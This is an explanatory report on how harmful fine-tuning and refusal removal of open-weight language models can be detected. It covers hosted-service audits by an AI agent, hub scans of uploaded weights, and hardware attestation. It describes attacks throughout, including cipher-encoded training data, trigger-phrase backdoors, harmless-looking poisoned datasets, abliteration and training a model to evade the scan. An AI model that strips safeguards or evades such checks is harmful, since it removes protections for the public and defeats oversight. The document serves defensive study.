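# Who can act on a harmful fine-tuning signature once model weights are public

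## What is a harmful fine-tuning signature, and who can see one?

An AI language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A company that trains a model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

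Harmful fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to remove its safeguards or add a harmful ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Harmful fine-tuning leaves a signature, meaning a measurable trace in the training data, the gradients, the activations or the weights (all explained below). Whether anyone can act on that trace depends mostly on where the training happened and who holds the weights afterwards.

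### How people change a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a new, usually small set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the trainer wants, and the software adjusts the weights to make that answer slightly more likely. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Most people want something ordinary from fine-tuning, such as medical notes in a particular format or better performance in a minority language. But developers also use training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can remove those refusals.

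Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people train a small add-on, called an adapter, instead. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay frozen. For each weight matrix the trainer wants to alter, the software learns two thin matrices and adds their product to the frozen original. The adapter is a small fraction of the model's size, and its maker can share it alone or merge it into a full copy of the model. The resulting change is "low-rank", meaning it is concentrated in a few directions, and some detectors look for this property, although harmless adapters have it too.

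Refusal removal, which its users call abliteration, edits a model's weights directly, without ordinary training. When a model is about to refuse, its internal state tends to show a characteristic pattern, and the refusal depends heavily on that pattern. Someone who has the weights can edit them so that the pattern no longer forms, and the model then mostly stops refusing. Hurtado (2026) notes in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* that such versions appear within days of a major release. Any model made by changing another model's weights, by any method, is a derivative of that model.

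The word "harmful" in the definition refers to a purpose, which measuring a file cannot reveal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a malicious actor who deliberately strips the safeguards from a well-meaning one who fine-tunes on innocent data, accidentally weakens the safeguards and then publishes the result. The two resulting models may behave alike. Being unable to tell them apart is tolerable if the response is to take a file down, but much less so if the response is to prosecute somebody.

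### The four kinds of signature

A data signature is harmful material in the training examples themselves. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company scans a customer's examples for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm before training starts, and the job fails if the scan finds too much. Such scans can miss attacks in which no single example looks harmful. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight attacks from the literature in which every line of the training data looked harmless on its own, and content moderation of the datasets caught none of them.

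A gradient signature is a pattern in how a training example would change the model's weights. For every example, the training software computes a gradient, which shows how to shift each weight to make the wanted answer more likely. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares that shift with the one that would make the model safer. As a proxy for safety, it uses how strongly the model prefers to open its reply to a harmful request with "I", as in "I can't", over "Sure". An example whose update pushes against safety counts as harmful, even if its text looks innocent. The Signature's strength varies considerably. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tested models that misbehaved broadly after training on insecure computer code. The gradients of the insecure examples resembled those of the models' later harmful answers more than the gradients of matched secure code did, but the effect was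 faint in a Qwen model and much clearer in a Mistral one (0.604 and 0.865, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

Activations are the intermediate values that a model computes between prompt and answer. Hurtado runs the same harmful and harmless requests through a suspect model and a reference model, the trusted original. The two kinds of request produce clearly different activations in an intact model, but most of that difference tends to vanish after refusal removal. Other fine-tunes also leave traces in activations, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one method for reading such traces. The investigator averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few words of generic text unrelated to the fine-tune, and an AI agent uses the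 result to work out what the training was for.

To find a weight-difference signature, an investigator subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect model's, without running any prompts, and examines the difference, for instance to see whether the change is concentrated in a few directions. The subtraction is hard to do without. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports a method that caught all five deliberately backdoored models with subtraction. When applied to the tuned weights alone, the method still worked perfectly on two of them but did no better than chance on another. Even a clean difference can mislead, because Hurtado's weight measure reacts to any concentrated edit, including one that makes a model safer.

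Companies look for internal traces as well as putting harmful questions to the model, because the questions catch crude cases but can miss others. Several of the tuned models that Egler and colleagues tested looked relatively safe on a standard set of harmful prompts, and gave harmful answers only when the prompts came in the form the attacker had trained for.

Training data and gradients exist only where the training takes place, and whoever runs the training can delete them afterwards. Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can run the model and record its activations. The weights and activations therefore remain available as evidence, but using them to identify a harmful fine-tuning signature depends on having a trusted reference model for comparison.

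### Who sees what

| Who is watching | Training data | Gradients | Activations and weight differences | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that runs hosted fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes, with its own original as the reference model | Often, if the tuned model stays on its servers |
| Model hub | Only what the uploader describes or publishes | No | Yes, given a trusted reference model | No |
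| Firm renting out bare machines | No | No | No | No, only signs of a workload |
| Anyone outside, when training runs on a private computer | No | No | No | No |

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies the data and the company trains the model on its own machines. This puts the company in by far the best position to see a harmful signature. It has the dataset and the model from before and after training, and it computes the gradients even if it never looks at them. It can also keep the tuned model on its own systems. For example, a model fine-tuned through one of Microsoft's hosted services "can't be downloaded", so every later use passes through Microsoft's systems. If a service does hand over the tuned weights, it can't see what happens to the model afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026,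 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027.

A model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models, receives a finished file and whatever its uploader writes about it. The hub can compute activations and weight differences, though this takes time and computing power. Working on a single workstation, Hurtado fully processed only 71 of the 273 models in his collection, because he had to download and run the full weights of each one. The original developer, a university group or a police laboratory can also download a public file and take the same measurements, but the hub can also remove it.

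A cloud firm that rents out bare machines knows what hardware a customer rented and for how long. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), this billing data can already show whether a customer could have run a very large training job. The paper also cites classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but warns that such results may not carry over to real conditions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats reliable classification as unsolved, particularly when customers disguise what they are doing. A finer method would check whether the weights in memory keep changing, as they do in training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated this method's feasibility as medium and estimated that it was less than three years away.

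Even if it arrives on time, the firm would know only that a customer is training something, not that the training is harmful. Much of this research is also about detecting very large training runs, and harmful fine-tuning runs are tiny. Casper and colleagues note that tampering with a model may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when the model resists thousands of training steps.

When someone fine-tunes a model on a private computer, no outsider sees the fine-tuning. Others may discover the resulting model later, if its maker uploads it or somebody traces a harmful output back to it, or they may never discover it.

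### Why a release cannot be undone

Late detection is still useful for a closed model because the company can fix or withdraw the version it serves. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing that model or publish a corrected version, but existing copies would keep working and OpenAI couldn't make anyone replace them.

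Most safeguards on a closed model stop working once its weights are published. Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards by how much control the developer needs over the place where the model runs. Rules about who may use the model require someone to control access, which nobody can do once the weights are public. Filters that block dangerous requests and answers are separate programs, so whoever runs the model can switch them off. The remaining safeguards are built into the weights, where the developer can leave out dangerous knowledge and train the model to refuse requests. Fine-tuning and refusal removal target the refusals first, though fine-tuning can also restore knowledge that a developer tried to erase.

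No one centrally monitors how people use open-weight models. A company that serves a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. Open-weight models pass between many people, often across borders, with one person modifying a file and another republishing it. Casper and colleagues note that this makes it harder to say who is accountable for a harm.

Hubs do take models down, so calling a release "irreversible" can overstate the matter a little. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal significantly hinders many casual malicious users. A motivated one can still find a copy stored or hosted elsewhere. The effect of a takedown therefore depends on whether the concern is casual or motivated users, and on how many copies exist by the time somebody notices the problem.

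### From seeing to effect

A signature makes a difference only if someone sees it, they or someone they can alert can act on it, and the action affects what people can do with the model. Acting requires both a practical means, such as a job to cancel or a file to delete, and the authority to use it.

People who can detect a harmful fine-tuning signature often lack the power to stop the model's use. A researcher who scans a public file may be nearly certain that someone has removed its safeguards, but can only report it to the hub. The hub can delete the file within minutes, but not the copies people have already downloaded. The police can seize a computer, but they first need a reason to look at it. A company that hosts fine-tuning can withhold a tuned model from a customer, but the customer can then download an open-weight model and train it at home. Developers can also build the response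 into a model before publishing it, so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model itself and nobody has to monitor it.

Acting on a harmful fine-tuning signature can have two kinds of effect. Prevention stops a harmful model from being made or from working. Deterrence discourages people from making or sharing one because they might be caught and penalised. Prevention requires only knowing that a model is harmful while there is still time to withhold it, whereas deterrence requires someone to link the model to a person. A weight difference can show that a file descends from Llama and no longer refuses harmful requests, but not who made it, so the link has to come from elsewhere, such as an account, a payment or a reused username. Records made for prevention may be thin for this purpose. For example, the safety evaluation in Microsoft's fine-tuning service logs only whether a model is deployable,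 which is enough for the company to block it but would be weak evidence in court. Deterrence also works only on people who expect to be caught, and someone training on a private computer has little reason to expect that.

Hosted fine-tuning companies, hubs, licensors, regulators and police each have part of what is needed to respond to a harmful fine-tuning signature. Which of them, if any, can both see a signature and act on it effectively?

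## What can a company that runs the fine-tuning do with a signature?

A company that runs hosted fine-tuning can refuse to finish a harmful job. This stops the customer from training the model if its weights are closed, but if they are public, the customer can continue the training elsewhere.

### Where the company can step in

The company can first act when a customer asks for access. No signature exists yet, so the company can only check who the customer is and decide whether to approve them. Microsoft (2026) lists reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by scoring its answers, as "gated" for GPT-5, so not every customer can use it. Identity checks won't stop a determined person with a plausible company, but they link any later evidence to a name.

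The customer then uploads a dataset, and the company can look for a data signature. If a scan like Microsoft's stops the job here, the company never trains the harmful model. Microsoft doesn't let customers adjust the thresholds, but it tells them which categories failed and invites them to fix the data and try again. This feedback helps an honest customer whose crime novels tripped the violence filter, but it also gives a dishonest one some idea of what the filter catches.

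Better scans of individual examples are unlikely to be enough. Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can build a harmful training set from examples that each look harmless. Davies and colleagues argued in 2025 that no check of individual examples can reliably catch such a set.

During training, the company can watch gradients and activations. It could run the gradient comparison that Hu and colleagues propose and drop the examples that push the model away from safety. Egler and colleagues list other defences that change the training, such as mixing safety examples into the customer's data or steering the model's activations away from undesirable concepts. These methods don't require the company to decide whether the customer is malicious, so a mistake makes an honest customer's model somewhat worse but doesn't block the whole job. Egler and colleagues also mention probes, which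 are small classifiers that read a model's activations. Youstra used them to detect training data written in cipher. The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe to their customers come before or after training, not during it.

After training, the company can test the model. OpenAI scores it in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions, sexual content involving minors and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many answers fail. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and doesn't charge for the training if it blocks the model. Since the company has both the original and tuned models, it can also compare their activations or subtract the original weights from the new ones.

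Withholding the finished model is the last step that fully prevents harm, because nobody outside the company has used the model yet. If the company releases the model but keeps it on its own servers, it can filter or log every request. This may catch a model that passed the tests but misbehaves when the customer prompts it in a particular way, though some harmful answers may already have gone out by then. The company can also close the customer's account, which cuts off access to the tuned model, but the customer can open another account under another name. If the company hands over the weights, it can no longer monitor the model's use or cut off access.

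### An auditor that can see the data and both models

Simple checks examine either the dataset or the finished model. Egler and colleagues gave an AI agent both, plus the original model, and asked it to investigate each fine-tuning job before release. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose language model with no special training for the task. It decided how to investigate each job and then gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The company would choose a threshold and block any job that scored above it.

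The agent had six tools:

- It could read single training examples.
- It could have another model summarise the whole dataset in chunks, so that it didn't miss a small harmful portion.
- It could put the same question to the original and tuned models and compare the answers.
- It could run a standard test of 330 harmful prompts.
- It could adapt that test to the attack it suspected, for instance by adding an instruction that kept recurring in the training data.
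- It could write and run code, mostly to encode prompts and decode answers.

The researchers made eight harmful models and five harmless ones through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Two of the harmful models dropped their safeguards when a particular instruction preceded the request, and two did so when the conversation was in code. One was trained on a mostly ordinary dataset with a small harmful part. Another misbehaved broadly after training on insecure code, and a variant did so only when given a trigger phrase. The last learned bad behaviour from number sequences generated by a misaligned model. The harmless models included ones trained on Kashmiri, on protein data, and on insecure code presented as teaching material.

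The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, giving 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set. With all its tools, it caught 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught every attack at least some of the time, but seldom the one based on number sequences, where the data contained no visible clue.

| Tools | Caught at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
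|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful prompts | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading the dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions and standard prompts | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Dataset, questions and adapted prompts | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Dataset, questions and summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
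| Dataset, questions, adapted prompts and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The dataset was the most useful single resource, because it let the agent form a theory and test it instead of guessing how to provoke the tuned model. The agent worked out one cipher from three training examples, encoded a request for bomb-making instructions, and sent it to both models. The original model gave a confused reply, and the tuned model answered the request. Someone outside the company with only the weights wouldn't have had those examples to start from.

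The results for the larger tool sets are harder to interpret. Adding summaries to the adapted prompts cut detection at 1% false positives from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding code then raised it to 56.2%. The agent probably didn't become that much worse and then that much better. More tools raised its scores for harmful models but also for some harmless ones, because a capable auditor can coax a bad answer out of almost any model. When only 1% false positives are allowed, one or two audits that give a harmless model a top score can decide the result. Across all thresholds, the full set of tools separated harmful from harmless models slightly less well than the dataset alone (0.811 against 0.849, where 0.5 is guessing), so the 56.2% reflects a threshold that happens to favour the full set.

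The 1% false positive rate is also uncertain. It comes from one false positive in 100 harmless audits, which covered only five models. The researchers chose the threshold on the same audits they used to report the rate. A service with thousands of customers could easily see a rate several times higher.

Even if the false-positive rate really were 1%, most flags would be wrong when harmful jobs are rare. Suppose a service runs 100,000 jobs, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The agent would flag about 56 of the 100 harmful jobs and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 19 would be right. If 1 job in 100 were harmful, a little over a third of the flags would be right. That's accurate enough to decide which jobs a person should look at, but not to close accounts automatically.

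Some of the false alarms identified models with real safety problems. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Stanford HAI (2024) had already reported some accidental damage of this kind from harmless, commonly used datasets. A company has reason to withhold or repair such a model, but no reason to accuse the customer.

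Cost is not the main obstacle. An audit that only read the dataset and questioned both models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. It caught 20.3% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate, and the versions with more tools cost more. Egler and colleagues also ran ten cheap audits of each model and gave the reports to an eleventh agent, which could investigate further before giving a verdict. With no false positives, this caught 49.4%, against 5.6% for a single cheap audit. Ten audits at roughly $1 each, plus the final one, would add around a tenth to the price of an average job. For a company worried about blocking honest customers, this looks like a better design than the one behind the headline figure.

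An attacker who knows about the agent will try to fool it. The researchers tried to distract it with misleading training examples and failed, but they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed. Better auditors should help, and models far more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025, are now available. But a stronger model may also refuse the work. The researchers avoided the larger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to deal with weapons-related or explicit cipher material. A company that wants to use its strongest model as an auditor may have to relax some of that model's safeguards first.

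### What the services offer in late 2026

OpenAI, whose service Egler and colleagues tested, is winding down its fine-tuning platform. It first turned away new customers, then two months later, in July 2026, stopped accepting jobs from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Tuned models run only on OpenAI's systems and stop working when the company retires the model they're based on. OpenAI says GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last customers lose the ability to start new jobs. All tuned versions of those models, harmful or not, will shut down too, unless a customer arranges to keep them running on dedicated capacity. The publisher of an open-weight model can't retire its derivatives this way. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice for closing the platform, so the decision shouldn't be credited to safety.

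Google still offers fine-tuning for both its closed and open-weight models, but on very different terms. Its developer service for Gemini, which is closed, has had no tunable model since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. Its business platform, Google Cloud, still lets customers train Gemini on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or by scoring its attempts. Customers then send requests to the tuned model through an endpoint, an address on Google's servers, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Google can therefore monitor the tuned model or switch it off.

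The same platform also tunes open-weight models, including Gemma, Qwen, Llama and GLM. For these models, Google puts the finished weights in the storage of the customer, who can export them and run them elsewhere, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. The instructions don't mention a safety test between training and delivery, though Google may run checks that it doesn't describe there.

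Customers can also supply their own starting model, such as one from Hugging Face, if it has the same architecture as a model that Google supports. This undermines a before-and-after comparison, because Egler and colleagues assumed that the model was harmless before the customer's training and looked only for harm that the training added. If someone has already removed the safeguards from the supplied model, the training may add nothing suspicious. The company would need to compare the result with the developer's original release instead of the customer's file.

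Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, runs Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Tinker manages scheduling, chips and saved copies of the model, and supports models as large as the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). Customers pay by the amount of text they train on and can download the result, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights*.

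Thinking Machines has since published its own model, Inkling, which people can tune on Tinker or download, according to Product Hunt's *Tinker*. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies in both cases. It forbids removing the model's safeguards to do anything else the policy bans, such as making malicious code or sexual material involving children. The company can notice a breach on Tinker, but it cannot see one when someone trains a downloaded copy at home.

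| Service | New fine-tuning jobs | Where the tuned model goes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT models | Active existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 | Stays with OpenAI |
| Microsoft, GPT-5 by reinforcement | Gated access | Stays with Microsoft |
| Google Cloud, Gemini | Yes | Stays with Google |
| Google Cloud, open-weight models | Yes | Customer's storage, with export allowed |
| Tinker, open-weight models | Yes | Customer can download it |

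Companies that offer closed models have the most control over a tuned model, but a refusal was already effective for those models. Services that tune open-weight models compete partly by letting customers take the weights with them. They could still run the same audit before handing a model over, since they have the dataset and the model from before and after tuning.

### What a refusal costs the customer

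If the company behind a closed model checks fine-tuning jobs poorly, customers can use its service to remove the model's safeguards. Stanford HAI reported that researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, with only ten training examples and for less than $0.20. A check that stopped them would have prevented the unsafe version from existing, because only OpenAI could train GPT-3.5 Turbo. The refused customer could still turn to an open-weight model, but it would be less capable, since Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by less than a year.

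If the job uses an open-weight model, the customer can keep the same model and train it on a rented bare machine or their own. The cost of renting depends on how many chips they need, for how long, and the hourly price. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Inkling has 975 billion weights, which take up 1,950 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 25 of these chips. The customer might rent 32 to leave some room for training.

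Suppose each chip rents for $3 an hour. The small model's one hour on one chip would cost $3, and Inkling's two hours on 32 chips would cost $192. At ten times that rental price, they would cost $30 and $1,920. The average hosted job in the auditing study cost $120, although those jobs varied in size and used different models. Casper and colleagues estimate that tampering with a model costs tens of dollars, which is in the same range. A criminal group could afford any of these sums, and even a teenager could afford the lower ones.

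A refusal creates more extra work than extra expense. Customers pay Tinker to handle the machines, so someone it turns away has to do that work or find another service. Running one chip is fairly easy, but running 32 that have to work together is considerably harder, so a refusal probably delays misuse of the largest open-weight models more than misuse of small ones. Hurtado observed that versions of models that don't refuse requests appear within days of a major release, so a customer who is turned away can often download what they wanted instead of training it.

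Wrongly refused customers can leave too. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training a model to plan data analysis complained that a dataset that had previously passed the safety tests was now failing them under the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again. A customer in that position with an open-weight model might move the work to a private machine, and the service would then have fewer honest jobs to compare suspicious ones with.

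In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes this central to his argument against restricting access. He argues that if companies and governments close the supervised routes without offering others, people move from places that auditors can partly see to places they can hardly see. His evidence comes mostly from related cases. After the United States restricted chip exports, smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both cases show motivated people getting round a restriction. But how much a refusal prevents depends on how many people give up after a service refuses their fine-tuning job, which neither case measures.

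Gomes expects subsidised access to monitored cloud services to keep more people where auditing is possible, though not those who specifically want to avoid it. That seems right, and it suggests a modest aim for screening open-weight jobs. A company can catch careless attackers, stop some unskilled ones, and repair models that honest customers have weakened by accident, but a skilled attacker who knows that the service audits jobs will probably never submit one.

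### Could rental firms keep a record?

If refused customers move to rented machines, the rental firm is the next company that might notice them. It normally sees only that a chip is busy. Gomes proposes changing this with attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed record of what it ran. He suggests logging training runs this way and capping how much computing a customer can do without such a record.

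In a typical design, the chip holds a secret key that its owner can't read. Before a job starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a genuine chip ran that exact software. To be useful against harmful fine-tuning, the signed record would also need fingerprints of the training data and of the weights before and after training. A fingerprint identifies a file without revealing its contents, so the customer's data could stay private until an investigator had grounds to ask for it.

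Such a record still wouldn't show that a job was harmful. To prevent harm, someone would have to audit the data and the finished model before the customer could take the model away, and the rental firm would be running something close to hosted fine-tuning. The log is more useful after a harmful model appears online, when an investigator could search it for the model's fingerprint and find the account used to make the model. But an ordinary fingerprint matches only an identical file, so compressing the model or merging in an adapter would prevent a match.

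A cap on unrecorded computing is hard to set because these fine-tuning jobs are so small. By a common estimate, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of text. Training an 8-billion-weight model on a million tokens would then take about 5 × 10^16 operations. The European Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose AI is 10^23, about two million times more. A data-centre chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish the job in about two minutes, so a cap low enough to catch it would also catch almost everyone else who rents a chip. Gomes points out that the most dangerous modifications need negligible computing power and so escape rules based on the scale of training, but his own cap has the same problem.

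Recording every run, however small, avoids having to set a limit but requires much more from everyone involved. Rental firms would need chips that can attest to their work, software to collect the records, and rules about who may read them and for how long. Someone would have to verify the records across borders, since customers can rent machines abroad as easily as at home. Gomes suggests an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, and acknowledges unsolved problems with older hardware, the number of records and civil liberties. Older hardware is the hardest of these problems to solve, because the chips people already own will keep working without attestation for years, and one chip is enough for a small model.

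## How reliably can a scan of uploaded weights find a harmful derivative?

When someone trains a model on a private machine and then uploads it, a hub has little more than the finished file to examine. Scanning that file works fairly well for detecting stripped models, which are models whose refusals someone has removed. Hurtado caught about nine in ten of them, even in model families he had left out when setting his threshold, but he also wrongly flagged about one in nine harmless models. Those false alarms matter because a typical batch of uploads probably contains far more harmless models than stripped ones.

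### Two ways to measure a missing refusal

Hurtado's scan combines a measurement of activations with a measurement of weights. Both compare the suspect model with a reference model.

The activation measurement uses 500 pairs of requests. Each pair has a harmful request and a harmless one on a similar topic that starts with the same verb, so that any difference reflects refusal and not subject matter. Hurtado runs them through the reference model and records the activations at the end of each request. In each layer, the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones gives a direction, called the refusal direction. A model's gap is the distance between the two averages along that direction:

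gap(M) = average over the middle layers of (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) · r

Here M is the model, each μ is an average activation in that model, and r is the refusal direction taken from the reference model. The dot means that only the part of the difference lying along r counts. The activation gap, ρ, compares the two models:

ρ = gap(suspect) / gap(reference)

If the reference model's averages are 10 units apart and the suspect's are 9, ρ is 0.9 and the refusal mechanism is probably intact. If the suspect's are only 1 unit apart, ρ is 0.1 and most of the mechanism is gone. Dividing by the reference model's gap lets one threshold work for model families whose activations differ in scale.

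For the weight measurement, Hurtado subtracts the suspect's weights from the reference model's in two matrices of each middle layer. Any such difference is a sum of simple changes, each acting in a single direction. The sizes of these changes are called singular values, written σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on from the largest down. The score is the share of the total that lies in the largest one:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …), averaged over the matrices

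With sizes of 3, 1 and 1, E₁ would be 9/11, or about 0.82. Refusal removal often deletes a single direction, which puts E₁ close to 1. In Hurtado's test, E₁ was at least 0.5 in 90% of the models with refusal removed, compared with 22% of the harmless ones.

This measurement comes from *Watch the Weights*, which used it to flag conversations while a model is running. The method takes the 20 largest directions of change in each matrix and checks whether a conversation pushes the activations unusually far along any of them. The tests used backdoored models, which drop their safeguards when a secret trigger appears. In eight of nine sets of models, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the conversations containing the trigger, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. It flagged under 1% of ordinary conversations. A hub, however, needs to judge a model file rather than individual conversations. Hurtado kept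 the idea that the largest directions of change reflect what the fine-tuning was for, and used it to compute a single score for the whole model.

The activation gap misses some stripped models. It is measured along only one direction, and some newer tools remove refusal along several, so it captures only part of their edit. It can also miss stripped reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, because whether they refuse may be determined during that reasoning, after the point where Hurtado takes his measurement. In both cases the weight change is still concentrated, so E₁ stays high.

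E₁ has the opposite weakness, since it also reacts to harmless concentrated edits. When Hurtado trained a stripped model to refuse again, it refused every harmful test request, up from 12%, but its E₁ was still 1.0. The activation gap is meant to distinguish such edits from harmful ones, because it depends on whether the model still processes harmful requests differently from harmless requests.

To combine the two, Hurtado puts each measurement on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, an operation written z. He then adds them, with the sign of ρ reversed because a low gap is the suspicious result:

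s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

A higher s means the model is more suspect. He also tried weighting the two measurements with a fitted statistical model, but this did no better than simply adding them.

### How the combined scan performed

Hurtado's collection covers the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Of the 71 models he fully processed, 57 answered harmful requests. The other 14 were labeled uncensored but still refused, so he excluded them. A model's name is therefore poor evidence by itself. He compared the 57 with a separate set of 37 harmless models, made up of 26 fine-tunes on ordinary instructions, 9 merges (models made by blending the weights of others) and 2 general instruction-trained models.

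| Score | AUROC | Stripped models caught, unseen families | Harmless models flagged, unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measurements | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| Activation gap only | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight share only | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen stripped model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The 57 stripped and 37 harmless models can be paired in 2,109 ways, so an AUROC of 0.95 means that the scan gave the stripped model the more suspicious score in about 2,000 of those pairs.

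AUROC measures performance across every possible threshold, which makes it useful for comparing methods. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses it partly because it doesn't require committing to a particular false positive rate. But a hub has to pick a threshold, which fixes its false positive rate, and deal with the resulting errors.

The last two columns of the table are therefore more informative. Hurtado set the threshold using all the families except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each family. Combining the measurements helped a good deal, since the activation gap alone flagged over a quarter of the harmless models and the weight share alone missed over a quarter of the stripped ones. An earlier activation scan by Glen Messenger, which also compares the suspect with a trusted original, caught only 42% on the same test. The rates are rough because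 there were so few models, with 95% confidence intervals of 81% to 96% for detection and 3% to 22% for false positives.

Hurtado's study can't show that the scan finds anything a behavioural test would miss, because every stripped model in it had already failed one. Hurtado identified those models by asking harmful questions and having another AI model judge the answers. A judge from a different developer agreed on 55 of the 59 models it checked. The test set wasn't designed to include models that look safe on standard questions, where an internal scan would be most valuable. The scan may still be quicker than a behavioural test, because the weight half needs no prompts and the activation half doesn't need the model to write an answer.

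An owner with full access to a model's weights can also train it to pass the scan and still answer harmful requests. Hurtado demonstrated this on one small Qwen model. Evading the scan seems to take deliberate effort, since E₁ stayed high in six ordinary fine-tunes he examined, even as the models lost their refusals.

### What a flag is worth when most uploads are harmless

Suppose a hub scans 10,000 uploads, of which 1% are stripped. At Hurtado's rates for unseen families, the scan catches 90 of the 100 stripped models. It also flags 11% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 1,089 models, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

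| Share of uploads that are stripped | Stripped models caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 1,089 | 8% |
| 5% | 450 | 1,045 | 30% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 880 | 67% |

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is uncertain. If 1% of uploads are stripped, about 23% of flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 3%, the bottom of Hurtado's interval, but only about 4% would be correct at a rate of 22%. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. A test with 37 harmless models can't establish a rate that low, since one false alarm among 37 is already 2.7%. Reasonable confidence in a 0.9% rate would require testing roughly 330 harmless models with no false alarms.

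Hurtado chose his harmless models to be hard cases, so the false-alarm rate on everyday uploads may be lower. At the threshold that worked best on the full set, the scan flagged 2 of the 9 merges and 3 of the 26 ordinary fine-tunes. His harmless set had no compressed copies of existing models, though hubs receive many of them. Compressing an intact model rounds its weights slightly, which should spread small changes over many directions, so the scan may rarely flag these copies. The set also had no models trained to be safer, and those could raise the rate.

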